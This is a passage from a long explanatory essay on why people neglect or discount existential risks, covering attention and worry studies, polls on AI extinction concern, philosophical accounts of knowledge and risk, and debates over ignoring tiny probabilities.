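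In her response, published in the same book, Susan Wolf suggests that the comparison might count against Scheffler's conclusion. If humanity's approaching end would take the meaning out of people's lives, it is hard to see why an end in the remote future does not, since humanity's achievements will perish either way. Alvy would then be right. Most people are sure that he is wrong, so perhaps they would also be wrong to despair at the nearer date. Wolf agrees that the news would be a terrible shock, but she thinks people might come to see that they still had reasons to go on, not least to look after and comfort one another.

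Her argument is strongest against the idea that nothing is worth doing unless it lasts forever. It has less force if people care about things that need a certain amount of time. A cure for cancer may take 30 years to find and would then relieve suffering for as long as people get cancer. Extinction next month would defeat that project, unlike extinction in five billion years. The same is true of bringing up children or keeping a language alive. People who care about such things have good reason to react differently to the two dates, even without any bias about time.

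Extinction in five billion years would also be a smaller loss than extinction next year, because people would live through the years in between. Someone who values a life in the remote future as much as one today should still find the earlier extinction vastly worse, because it would destroy nearly all of the future that Parfit thought made extinction so terrible. People's lack of concern about the death of the sun is therefore poor evidence that they discount the future.

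A fairer test would compare risks with nearly the same loss, such as a 1% chance of extinction in the 2030s and a 1% chance in the 2090s. If humanity could otherwise expect to last for many thousands of years, a difference of 60 years hardly changes how much is lost. People can still reasonably treat the dates differently, because a later danger leaves more time to prevent it and most of the people they know today will have died by then. Someone who cares only about friends and family can care less about the later risk without making an error. But even that person has a stake in the 2090s, when a child born this year would be in their late sixties.

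## What decides which dangers get attention, and does one crowd out another?

People can have a stake in the 2090s and believe that humanity might not survive until then, yet go months without thinking about it. Decision weights and discounting describe how people treat a risk they are already considering. Most of the time they are thinking about something else, so what draws their attention to a risk needs a separate explanation.

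Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, shows that people can think a catastrophe is likely without making it a priority. The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, put other issues first.

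Most voters who named AI were not expecting extinction, so they were presumably thinking of jobs or something else. A low ranking also doesn't prove that people haven't thought about the risk, since some may have decided that politicians can't do anything about it.

### Examples that come to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman named this shortcut the availability heuristic in 1973. In one of their experiments, people tended to say that more English words start with K than have K as their third letter. The opposite is true in ordinary text, but words are easier to recall by their first letter.

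The shortcut usually works, because people come across common things more often. It fails when something other than frequency, such as news coverage, makes examples easy to recall. When people think about extinction, they can only recall events that resemble it. COVID-19 gave people a recent example of a pandemic, but nobody alive has seen a volcanic eruption that threatened civilisation. Pandemics could therefore seem more urgent than volcanoes, whatever the true probabilities.

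Events also affect what people talk about. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) counted how many of the links that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020 mentioned climate change or global warming. Sharing of these links rose in the autumn of 2020, during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again. The rise was largest in the western states, which were closest to the worst of the fires and droughts.

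### When ignoring a rare event saves effort

Economists have a more charitable explanation for neglect, which is that learning about a danger may not be worth the effort. Christopher Sims introduced this theory, called rational inattention, in 2003. *Costly Attention and Retirement* (2019) applies it to people who are unsure of their state pension age. They could find out the exact age, but in the model being perfectly informed is "rarely optimal", because removing the last bit of uncertainty takes more effort than it is worth.

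A simplified example shows why rare events might get less attention. Planning for an event usually helps only if the event happens. Suppose an hour of planning would save you £10,000 in a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, or £60 in a nuisance with a 50% chance. On average, the hour would save you £10 if you planned for the disaster and £30 if you planned for the nuisance. If you value your time at £20 an hour, only the nuisance is worth planning for.

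From the outside this looks just like threshold neglect, but the choice changes with the stakes. If the hour would save £100,000 in a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, it is worth £100 on average, so spending it makes sense. Someone who treats every 1 in 1,000 chance as zero would still do nothing. The theory doesn't explain why so many players in the farming game didn't insure against the rarest hazard, since they already knew the odds and the price.

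The argument is also somewhat circular. To decide that a danger isn't worth studying, a person needs a rough idea of how likely and how bad it is, which is much of what they would learn by studying it. Someone who has never looked into engineered pandemics, for example, has no basis for saying that an hour on the subject would be wasted.

Economists can also make the theory fit almost anything. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) shows that in most settings the theory places no limits on what information people end up with, unless economists add assumptions about how much effort it takes to acquire information. Those assumptions are hard to check. Economists can easily choose ones that would make it rational to ignore a given danger, but that isn't evidence that people ignore it for that reason.

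The reasoning fails when the person who decides whether to pay attention won't bear most of the loss. Suppose a company worth £1 billion runs a laboratory with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would bankrupt the company and cost everyone else £100 billion. A £5 million safety study would halve that chance. On average, the study would save the company £500,000 and everyone else £50 million. The company is better off without the study, even though it would be worth ten times its price to everyone else.

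Ordinary citizens gain little individually from studying an unlikely catastrophe. But one specialist's knowledge can serve everybody, so most people can sensibly know nothing about asteroids as long as astronomers are watching for them. If nobody is watching for a danger, voters who never think about it won't notice, and politicians have little reason to get someone to watch for it.

### Is there a limited supply of worry?

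Kunreuther and Slovic thought people have a limited capacity for concern. Psychologists now call a similar idea the "finite pool of worry": when people worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Some studies of the 2008 recession supported this idea, since concern about climate change fell as economic worries grew. COVID-19 was a better test because it arrived suddenly and affected nearly everyone.

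Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked how much people in the United States, Italy and China paid attention to several threats and worried about them during the pandemic. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. Worry about the two threats tended to rise together, and people's belief that the threats were related did not fully explain this. The researchers conclude that attention may be limited but that there is little evidence that worry is.

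In Britain, COVID-19 seems to have done little to crowd out concern about climate change. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, by Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, reports on a survey of the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. Their ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of four measures. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", ratings fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. During lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% thought the reverse.

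But people talked about climate change far less. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before March 2020 to 0.064% from March to August 2020, when 1.5% contained "covid". That share might have fallen only because people were tweeting more about everything else, but Spisak and colleagues found that on Facebook the number of climate links fell too. Their share of all links dropped from a daily median of 0.25% to 0.05% in late March 2020.

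Sharing a link isn't the same as thinking about its subject, and news outlets may have published fewer climate stories to share. Spisak and colleagues also caution that people may tell surveys they are worried because they think they ought to be, which would make worry look steadier than it is. That is a fair concern, but the British participants had the same reason to exaggerate in 2019 as in 2020, so it probably doesn't conceal a large fall. A bigger limitation is that Evensen and colleagues asked whether climate change was real and serious, which is closer to belief than to worry.

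The wider evidence is also mixed, according to *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health. The review cites work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry because they have known about it for so long. Whether participants had heard about the Australian wildfires, melting glaciers, or any of four other climate stories did not correlate significantly with changes in how serious they thought the problem was. If familiarity is why people kept worrying about climate change, newer and stranger dangers such as engineered pathogens might lose people's attention more easily in a crisis, but none of these studies tested that.

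### Do warnings of AI extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the debate about AI and extinction say that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Some add that this suits technology companies. In 2023, *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* recounts that extinction was by then a topic at the White House and 10 Downing Street. The complaint is plausible because ministers and journalists have limited time.

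*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the effect on the public in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items to read like the *New York Times*. Everyone then rated what AI might do. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

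| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The only hint of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Headlines about extinction made people take it more seriously and, if anything, made present harms seem slightly more credible too.

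In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. But they rated the impact of both about equally, even though they were rating how bad each harm would be if it happened. The ten-point scale may partly explain this, since it leaves little room to rate extinction as thousands of times worse than biased software, but the result also resembles the scope insensitivity found in other studies.

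The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms, but much weaker evidence about whether it draws attention away from them. The researchers asked participants to rate present harms, so nobody had a chance to forget about misinformation or lost jobs. The COVID-19 studies suggest that attention can fall sharply while worry stays the same. Even if every number in the table is right, discussing extinction could still take up time that a parliamentary committee would otherwise give to discrimination. Testing that would mean measuring news coverage, legislators' time or research funding. Talk of extinction might also bring more attention to present harms by getting AI onto the agenda.

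### Widespread concern, low priority

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. But 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

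Other polls that month found much the same. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow AI development rather than stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. Quinnipiac ran its poll after prominent warnings about rogue AI agents, so concern may have been at a high point.

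The longer trend is less dramatic. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. By the end of 2024 the figure for AI had fallen to 36%, MarketingProfs reported, and it rose again during 2025. The Quinnipiac figure is not directly comparable, because it is easier to be concerned that AI *could* threaten survival than that it *will* end the human race.

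Concern about AI has also become more politically divided. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide that month, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. The technology is the same for both sides, so people's politics probably influence which warnings they hear or whom they believe.

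Very few people volunteer AI as a priority. Each month, Gallup asks Americans to say in their own words what the country's most important problem is. In the September 2026 results of Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% named the advancement of computers and technology, a category broader than AI. The environment, pollution and climate change together also got 1%, while 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% the cost of living.

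| Poll (2026) | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Jain, May–June | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
| Jain, May–June | AI is one of their top two issues | 6% |
| Gallup, September | Technology is the country's most important problem | 1% |

Some of this drop comes from the questions, since people can say they are concerned about any number of issues but have to leave some out when they name a top one. Gallup also asks about the country's problems today, which gives people little reason to mention the end of the world. But the pattern held during the November midterm campaign, when the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI in a poll covered in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

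The significance of the 73% is debatable. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of an earlier poll, one commenter said that people asked about something they know nothing about give answers that are easily swayed and don't affect how they vote. Another replied that such answers still show how people would react if the subject became prominent. Jain expects opinion to move quickly once people see AI's effects in their own lives. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, feared that opinion wouldn't move without a crisis.

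### An evening at Harvard

A book talk at Harvard in March 2026 gives some idea of what happens when people do pay attention to a danger. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

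*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but 61% of people chose the same band both times, and the average rose only from about 51% to 57%.

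Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

The audience was not typical, since people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. There was also no comparison group, and the audience heard arguments during their hour on the subject, so the newcomers may have changed their minds because they learned something.

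What people hear probably matters more than how long they spend hearing it, since the short course in Coleman and colleagues' experiment lowered estimates of the chance of extinction. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience right after the event, which was too early to tell whether the higher estimates would last.

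## When do high stakes make an unlikely possibility worth taking seriously?

People who install smoke alarms usually think a fire is unlikely, but they plan for one anyway. To believe that something will happen, a person normally has to think it much more likely than not. Whether to plan for it also depends on how much money and effort planning takes and how much harm it could prevent. Someone who is asked about preparing for an engineered pandemic may reply that they don't believe there will be one. They may be right, but they haven't said whether preparing is worthwhile.

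### How likely is likely enough?

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and completely prevents a loss *L*, which otherwise has a probability *p* of happening. Anyone who takes the precaution pays *C* for certain, and anyone who doesn't has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Dividing both sides by *L* gives the rule:

*p* > *C*/*L*

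Say a village has a 1% chance this year of a flood that would do £2 million of damage, and a £5,000 barrier would keep all the water out. The ratio of cost to loss, *C*/*L*, is 5,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.25%. The chance of a flood is four times that, so the barrier is clearly worth building, even though the villagers can be 99% sure there will be no flood. A year without a flood wouldn't show that building it was a mistake.

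Few precautions work completely. If the barrier only reduces the chance of a flood from *p* to *q*, it is worth building when *p* − *q* is greater than *C*/*L*. A barrier that stopped half of all floods would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which is still enough to justify building it, but stopping only a tenth would cut the risk by 0.1 points, which is not. The size of the reduction matters for extinction risks because even an expensive programme may change the probability only slightly.

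The rule treats a loss twice as large as exactly twice as bad, so people who could not recover from a flood have reason to pay more for protection than it allows. But it shows why no single probability separates the dangers worth planning for from the rest. An alarm is well worth buying for a 1% chance of a house fire, even though an umbrella isn't worth carrying for a 1% chance of rain. Threshold neglect is a mistake whenever *C*/*L* is lower than a person's threshold and the probability falls between the two.

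### Which possibilities may people ignore?

Nobody can do this sum for everything that might happen, so people have to ignore most possibilities. A puzzle about knowledge has led philosophers to consider when this is justified. You know where your car is parked, but you can't rule out that a thief has driven it away. On the relevant alternatives account, you can know something without ruling out every way you might be wrong, as long as you can rule out the relevant ones.

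The philosopher David Lewis (1996) gave a well-known version of this account in *Elusive knowledge*. In his version, a person knows something if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that the people discussing the person's knowledge are properly ignoring. Most of the paper sets out rules for when a possibility is properly ignored.

Some of Lewis's rules forbid ignoring a possibility. We may never ignore what is actually the case, so nobody can know something false. We may not ignore a possibility that the person in question believes to a sufficient degree, or should, given the evidence. The same goes for a possibility that closely resembles one we can't ignore. Lewis uses this last rule to explain why you don't know that your lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds. Your ticket could win in just the way any other ticket could, and one of them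 will, so we can't ignore the possibility that yours wins.

Other rules give permission, though good reasons can override them. We may assume that perception, memory and testimony are working normally, that a sample is representative, and that the best explanation of our evidence is true. We may also ignore what everyone around us ignores, if everyone knows that they do.

In his rule about belief, Lewis suggests that how strongly we must believe in a possibility before we have to take it seriously may depend on how bad a mistake would be. When error would be especially disastrous, "few possibilities may be properly ignored". Jurors, for example, must take seriously doubts that would be out of place in gossip. They may still ignore the possibility that a very well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, unless the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer.

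Lewis's final rule, about attention, is that people can't properly ignore a possibility they are thinking about, because they aren't ignoring it at all. Once a lawyer mentions the dog, the jurors may no longer be able to say truly that they know who did it. Lewis thinks this is why arguments for scepticism seem irresistible in a philosophy class but stop being convincing afterwards.

Most people who never think about extinction are ignoring a possibility that others also ignore, which Lewis's account permits. But the rule about belief overrides that permission for at least some existential risks, because the evidence makes them much more probable than the dog case and the stakes are about as high as they can be. On Lewis's account, then, people probably can't truly say that they *know* humanity will survive the century.

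Even if people don't know that a catastrophe won't happen, it doesn't follow that they should do anything about it. You don't know that your lottery ticket will lose either, but it would be unreasonable to spend the prize in advance. The rule about attention is an especially bad guide to precautions, since anyone could make a danger relevant just by mentioning it. Lewis did not offer his rules as a guide to action. He remarks that what matters most to jurors is "what we should believe to what degree" and how to vote, rather than whether they know.

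### Can you know less because more is at stake?

For Lewis, the standard for knowledge depends on the conversation. Jason Stanley, like Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, argues instead that it depends on the person whose knowledge is in question. If being wrong would be very bad for that person, they may need better evidence than someone with less at stake to know the same thing.

Philosophers usually argue about this using two versions of a story about a bank. Bob and his wife want to pay in money on a Friday afternoon, but the queues are long, so Bob suggests coming back on Saturday. His wife says lots of banks close on Saturdays. Bob replies that he knows this one will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version, little depends on when they pay the money in. In the other, they have written a large and important cheque, which will bounce if the money isn't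 in their account by Monday morning.

Bob has the same evidence in both stories, but the sensible choice may differ. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the bank will be closed, and queueing costs Bob $10 worth of time. If finding it closed would cause him $20 worth of inconvenience, *C*/*L* is 50%, which is above 5%, so he should go home. If a bounced cheque would cost him $5,000, *C*/*L* is 0.2%, which is below 5%, so he should queue.

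Fantl and McGrath argue that if you know something, you can rely on it in deciding what to do. Bob shouldn't rely on the bank being open when the cheque is important, so on their view he doesn't know that it will be open. The same reasoning applies to larger dangers. Someone on a train who reads an article about a possibly dangerous experiment might know that it is safe, while the scientist about to start it, who has read only the same article, does not.

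The traditional view is that Bob knows in both stories or in neither, since his evidence and the facts don't change. Anyone who holds that view and thinks he does know must accept that people sometimes shouldn't act on what they know, because Bob should still join the queue when the cheque is important. So when the stakes are high, "I know it won't happen" is a poor reason to skip a precaution, since either the stakes mean that the speaker doesn't know or knowing isn't enough.

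### What people say about Bob

Both Stanley and many philosophers who share Lewis's approach have appealed to how people ordinarily use the word "know". Rose, Machery and colleagues, in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, tested this by giving one of the two bank stories to 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries. They analysed the answers of the 3,530 who correctly said whether depositing the money was important. When Bob said he knew the bank would be open, 85% thought his statement was true in the low-stakes story and 82% in the high-stakes one.

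The story also told participants that the bank *would* be open, so some who said Bob knew may have meant only that he turned out to be right. To check, the researchers asked whether Bob knew or only thought he knew. Far fewer people said that he knew, but the stakes still made little difference, with 63% saying so when they were low and 58% when they were high. These small gaps were statistically significant because there were so many participants, but they fall far short of the switch from knowledge to ignorance that the philosophers had expected.

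Defenders of the stakes effect can cite experiments that use a different question. Pinillos (2012) asked how many times a student has to proofread an essay before he knows it has no typing errors. The median answer was two when errors hardly mattered and five when they mattered a lot. Rose and colleagues attribute this difference to the words "has to" rather than to knowledge, because other researchers found the same effect after replacing "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes".

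More recent work suggests that the effect of stakes depends on which question participants are asked. Porter and colleagues (2025), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, tested both kinds of question in 17 populations across 11 countries. The stakes had no detectable effect when the story fixed how much evidence a character had, but they did have an effect when participants said how much evidence the character needed. They conclude that people's beliefs about when to credit someone with knowledge don't match when they actually do so.

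Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019) found that some participants thought a character could never know, no matter how much evidence the character collected, and that this answer was more common when the stakes were high. They argue that this helps answer the objection that the question isn't about knowledge. Francis and Beaman (2023), in *The role of confidence in knowledge ascriptions*, found the stakes effect again, with no sign that it arose because participants themselves became less confident.

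A philosopher could also say that a theory of knowledge needn't match how people talk. Rose and colleagues accept that their results have little bearing on such a theory. But the theory then loses the support of ordinary speech, which was one of the main reasons for believing that stakes matter.

The question about proofreading is more useful for deciding on precautions because it is about how much checking is enough. People want more checking when a mistake would do more harm, which agrees with the *C*/*L* rule. They can see the need for more checking without changing their minds about what Bob knows.

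### Could it easily have happened?

Perhaps extinction seems remote because people measure risk by something other than probability. Duncan Pritchard (2015), in *Risk*, proposed that the risk of an event depends on how much would have to change about the actual world for it to happen. Philosophers call this the modal account because it concerns how "close" a possibility is. A lottery win is improbable but close, since only a few balls have to fall differently.

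Pritchard imagines two bombs hidden in a populated area. One will explode if six particular numbers come up in the next national lottery draw. The other will explode only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a sentence in Polish in her next speech. Although he stipulates that each bomb has a 1 in 14 million chance of exploding, he thinks the lottery bomb is clearly much riskier because it could so easily go off.

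In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) asked 105 people in Britain which bomb they would prefer if they had to live near one. Fifty-five preferred the bomb with the horse, 17 preferred the lottery bomb and 33 had no preference. Yet most said the two were equally likely to explode, including 38% of those who preferred the bomb with the horse. So Pritchard is right about which bomb people would choose, but not about how most of them judge the risk.

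Some participants may also have doubted the odds they were given. A bookmaker quoted the researchers 5,000 to 1 on a result similar to the ten-goal victory. If the other two events were just as unlikely and all three were independent, the chance of an explosion would be 1 in 125 billion. Anyone who suspected the odds were that low had reason to prefer that bomb simply because it seemed less likely to explode.

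The modal account might still explain why people who accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction find that chance hard to take seriously. They may feel that so much would have to go wrong that extinction is more like the Queen speaking Polish than like a lottery draw. But this doesn't fit every existential risk. A nuclear war could start with a false alarm and one bad decision, and an engineered virus could escape through a torn glove. If closeness determined people's reactions, both should seem far more pressing than a supervolcano. The survey didn't ask about extinction, and its results are weak evidence that closeness matters more to people than the odds.

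*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* objects that the modal account makes any radical change a low risk by definition, because a radically changed world is very unlike this one. People who worry about existential risk from AI would hardly accept that the risk is low for that reason. But the objection seems too quick, because Pritchard counts a bomb that would destroy a town as a close possibility if little is needed to set it off, however much the explosion would change. If only the trigger counts, though, judging the risk from AI requires deciding how much would have to change to produce a dangerous system, and that is as disputed as the probability of catastrophe.

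### Acting on closeness

The modal account is a poor guide to action. Ebert and colleagues imagine someone about to drill into a wall that may contain asbestos. No possible world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself, so if the wall contains asbestos, the modal risk of asbestos is as high as it can be. To judge that the risk is low, the person must therefore already think there is no asbestos, but they wanted to know the risk because they couldn't tell whether there was any.

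Pritchard's *In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (2022) distinguishes the actual risk from a person's best judgement of it on limited information. Pritchard says the modal account still helps with that judgement by showing what to look for. For instance, the operators of a nuclear power station should add a backup safety system so that more has to go wrong to cause a disaster. In *Are all truths maximally risky?*, Grossi accepts that whatever is true is at maximal risk, but would use the modal notion alongside probability, not in place of it.

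Backup safety systems are worth having mainly because they make accidents less likely. A power station with one safety system that has a 1 in a million chance of failing is exactly as likely to have a disaster as one with two independent systems that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, even though the second disaster requires two failures. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* shows that someone who still prefers the more distant danger, meaning the one that requires more to go wrong, will let more people die by repeating such choices. Suppose two hazards are equally probable, but the more distant one would kill 1,100 people and the closer one 1,000. If the difference in distance is large enough, that person will deal with the closer hazard first.

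Closeness also doesn't add up the way probability does. On the modal account, the risk that at least one of several things will happen is no greater than the risk of the closest one. But if there were 1,000 independent ways for civilisation to collapse this century, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 1%, even though each might seem far-fetched enough to dismiss. People who dismiss disasters one at a time can therefore miss a substantial danger without misjudging any single disaster.

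### When you are 99% sure there is no danger

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that being almost sure a danger is unreal does surprisingly little to reduce the expected stakes. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, while its concerned group put it at 20%. Someone who is 99% sure that the sceptics' figure is right, and gives the remaining 1% to the concerned group's, should put the chance at 0.99 × 0.12% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.32%. Nearly two-thirds of that comes from the concerned group's figure, even though it gets only 1% of the weight.

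Doubts about an argument can have the same effect. Chappell cites a 2010 paper by Ord and colleagues, who point out that when an argument gives a disaster a tiny probability, that figure may be "dwarfed by the chance that the argument itself is flawed". Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of destroying the Earth, but one in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster given a mistake would be 1 in 100,000, the possibility of a mistake adds 1 in 100 million to the risk, ten times the physicists' figure. But the 1 in 100,000 is a guess. A mistake in the calculation doesn't make the experiment dangerous, and there may be other good evidence that it is safe.

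Being 99% confident that a warning is baseless can divide the expected loss by 100, so it is also an exaggeration to say that such confidence changes little. The reduction won't affect the decision if the precaution would still be worth taking at a ten-thousandth of the original probability, but the expected benefit of the village's flood barrier was only four times its cost. Villagers who were 99% sure that the flood forecast was baseless, and that there was otherwise no risk, would be right not to build it. Chappell also accepts that large stakes on the other side could cancel out the remaining 1% chance, for example if the precaution might itself cause a catastrophe.

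Critics reply that the 1% needs defending too. *The nontrivial probability gambit*, part 10 of the *Epistemics* series on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticizes people who answer doubts about a claim by saying that it deserves at least some non-trivial probability, and that this is enough. The post points out that this answer doesn't directly address the complaint that the claim is implausible or lacks evidence.

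People can also invent any number of disasters. Suppose somebody lists 200 unrelated ones and, to be open-minded, asks us to give each a 1% chance of happening this century. Together, those chances would imply an 87% chance of at least one disaster. Nobody should believe that on the basis of a list alone. Even 1% is therefore a bold claim about an arbitrary disaster, and most of the 200 must be far less likely.

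This reply works against dangers that someone has merely imagined. It is much weaker against AI or engineered pathogens, where specialists have described how things could go wrong and forecasters have argued about the odds for months. Similarly, the jurors could ignore Lewis's dog until they had some reason to suspect a trainer. The evidence only has to make the danger more likely than *C*/*L*, even if it remains improbable.

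Checking whether any such evidence exists usually costs far less than a full precaution, so it can be worthwhile at a much lower probability. But if the possible loss is large enough, *C*/*L* becomes so small that the rule would recommend acting on a one in a trillion chance, and some decision theorists reject the rule at such odds.

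## Can it be rational to ignore a very small probability?

Multiplying gains and losses by their probabilities can give absurd answers even in a simple coin game. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the St Petersburg game in 1713. In a modern version, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each prize is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so each adds $1 to the expected winnings:

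1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/8 × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum is infinite because the coin can land tails any number of times in a row. Someone who cared only about expected winnings would pay any price to play, even though half of all games pay $2 and only one in 512 pays more than $1,000.

Bernoulli answered that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", as Kosonen (2022) reports in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. The French naturalist Buffon later put the limit at 1 in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which sensible people don't worry about. Under this limit, only the first 13 prizes count, so the game is worth about $13. Another explanation is that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, but the puzzle returns if the prizes are things people never tire of, such as days of life.

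People do seem to ignore outcomes that are unlikely enough. *People neglect small probability events* describes an experiment in which people said what they would pay for versions of the game with different maximum prizes. Their answers were much the same for every version with a top prize above €16. The economist Robin Hanson suspects that they were limiting how many possibilities they considered rather than rejecting small probabilities. Either way, the experiment doesn't show whether they were right to ignore the larger prizes.

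### Two modern defences

The philosopher Nicholas Smith (2014) argues that people can rationally ignore very small probabilities, though they don't have to. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) summarises Smith's reasoning. Any sensible theory lets people ignore outcomes that have no chance of happening. But people have limited time and can't work out probabilities to endless decimal places, so a rule they can follow must allow a margin of error. They may therefore also ignore probabilities just above zero.

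Wilkinson replies that the same reasoning applies to the new limit. If people may ignore anything below 1 in a million, a margin of error would let them ignore 2 in a million, then 3 in a million, and eventually everything. Smith could answer that people may apply the margin only once. But when the stakes are enormous, even that is hard to justify, because the difference between zero and 1 in a million can matter a great deal.

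Bradley Monton (2019) goes further than Smith and says that people *ought* to ignore very small probabilities. Maximising expected value works well over many gambles, but people live only once. Someone who took a one in a million gamble every day for 50 years would have less than a 2% chance of ever winning, so a high average payoff would be little comfort.

This argument works better for choices about a person's own life than for choices about helping others. Wilkinson points out that how well the world goes depends on many people's choices. If 8 billion people each took a separate one-in-a-million chance of saving a city, they would save about 8,000 cities. But if each attempt had a 1 in 10^100 chance of success, all 8 billion people together would still almost certainly achieve nothing.

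### Problems with a cut-off

Nobody has found a principled threshold below which a probability can be ignored. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and Monton suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's 1 in 10,000. Monton accepts that the choice is partly subjective. But any threshold leads to strange choices between chances just above and just below it. Under Buffon's, a 1 in 9,999 chance of saving one person is better than a 1 in 10,001 chance of saving a billion.

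Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off also leaves the original problem for probabilities just above it. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) consider a cut-off of 1 in 100,000. If there is no maximum to how good an outcome can be, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize still beats any certain benefit. That gamble seems hardly more sensible than one just below the cut-off. They suggest that making the cut-off vague might reduce this problem.

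Whether a probability is small enough to ignore can also depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars, with a loss of $1 as the worst result. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely results, from −$1 to $99,998. The average prize is nearly $50,000, but each result has only a 1 in 100,000 chance, so someone applying Buffon's limit would ignore them all. Someone could dismiss a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic in the same way, by dividing it among 100 equally likely pathogens and ignoring each 1 in 100,000 chance.

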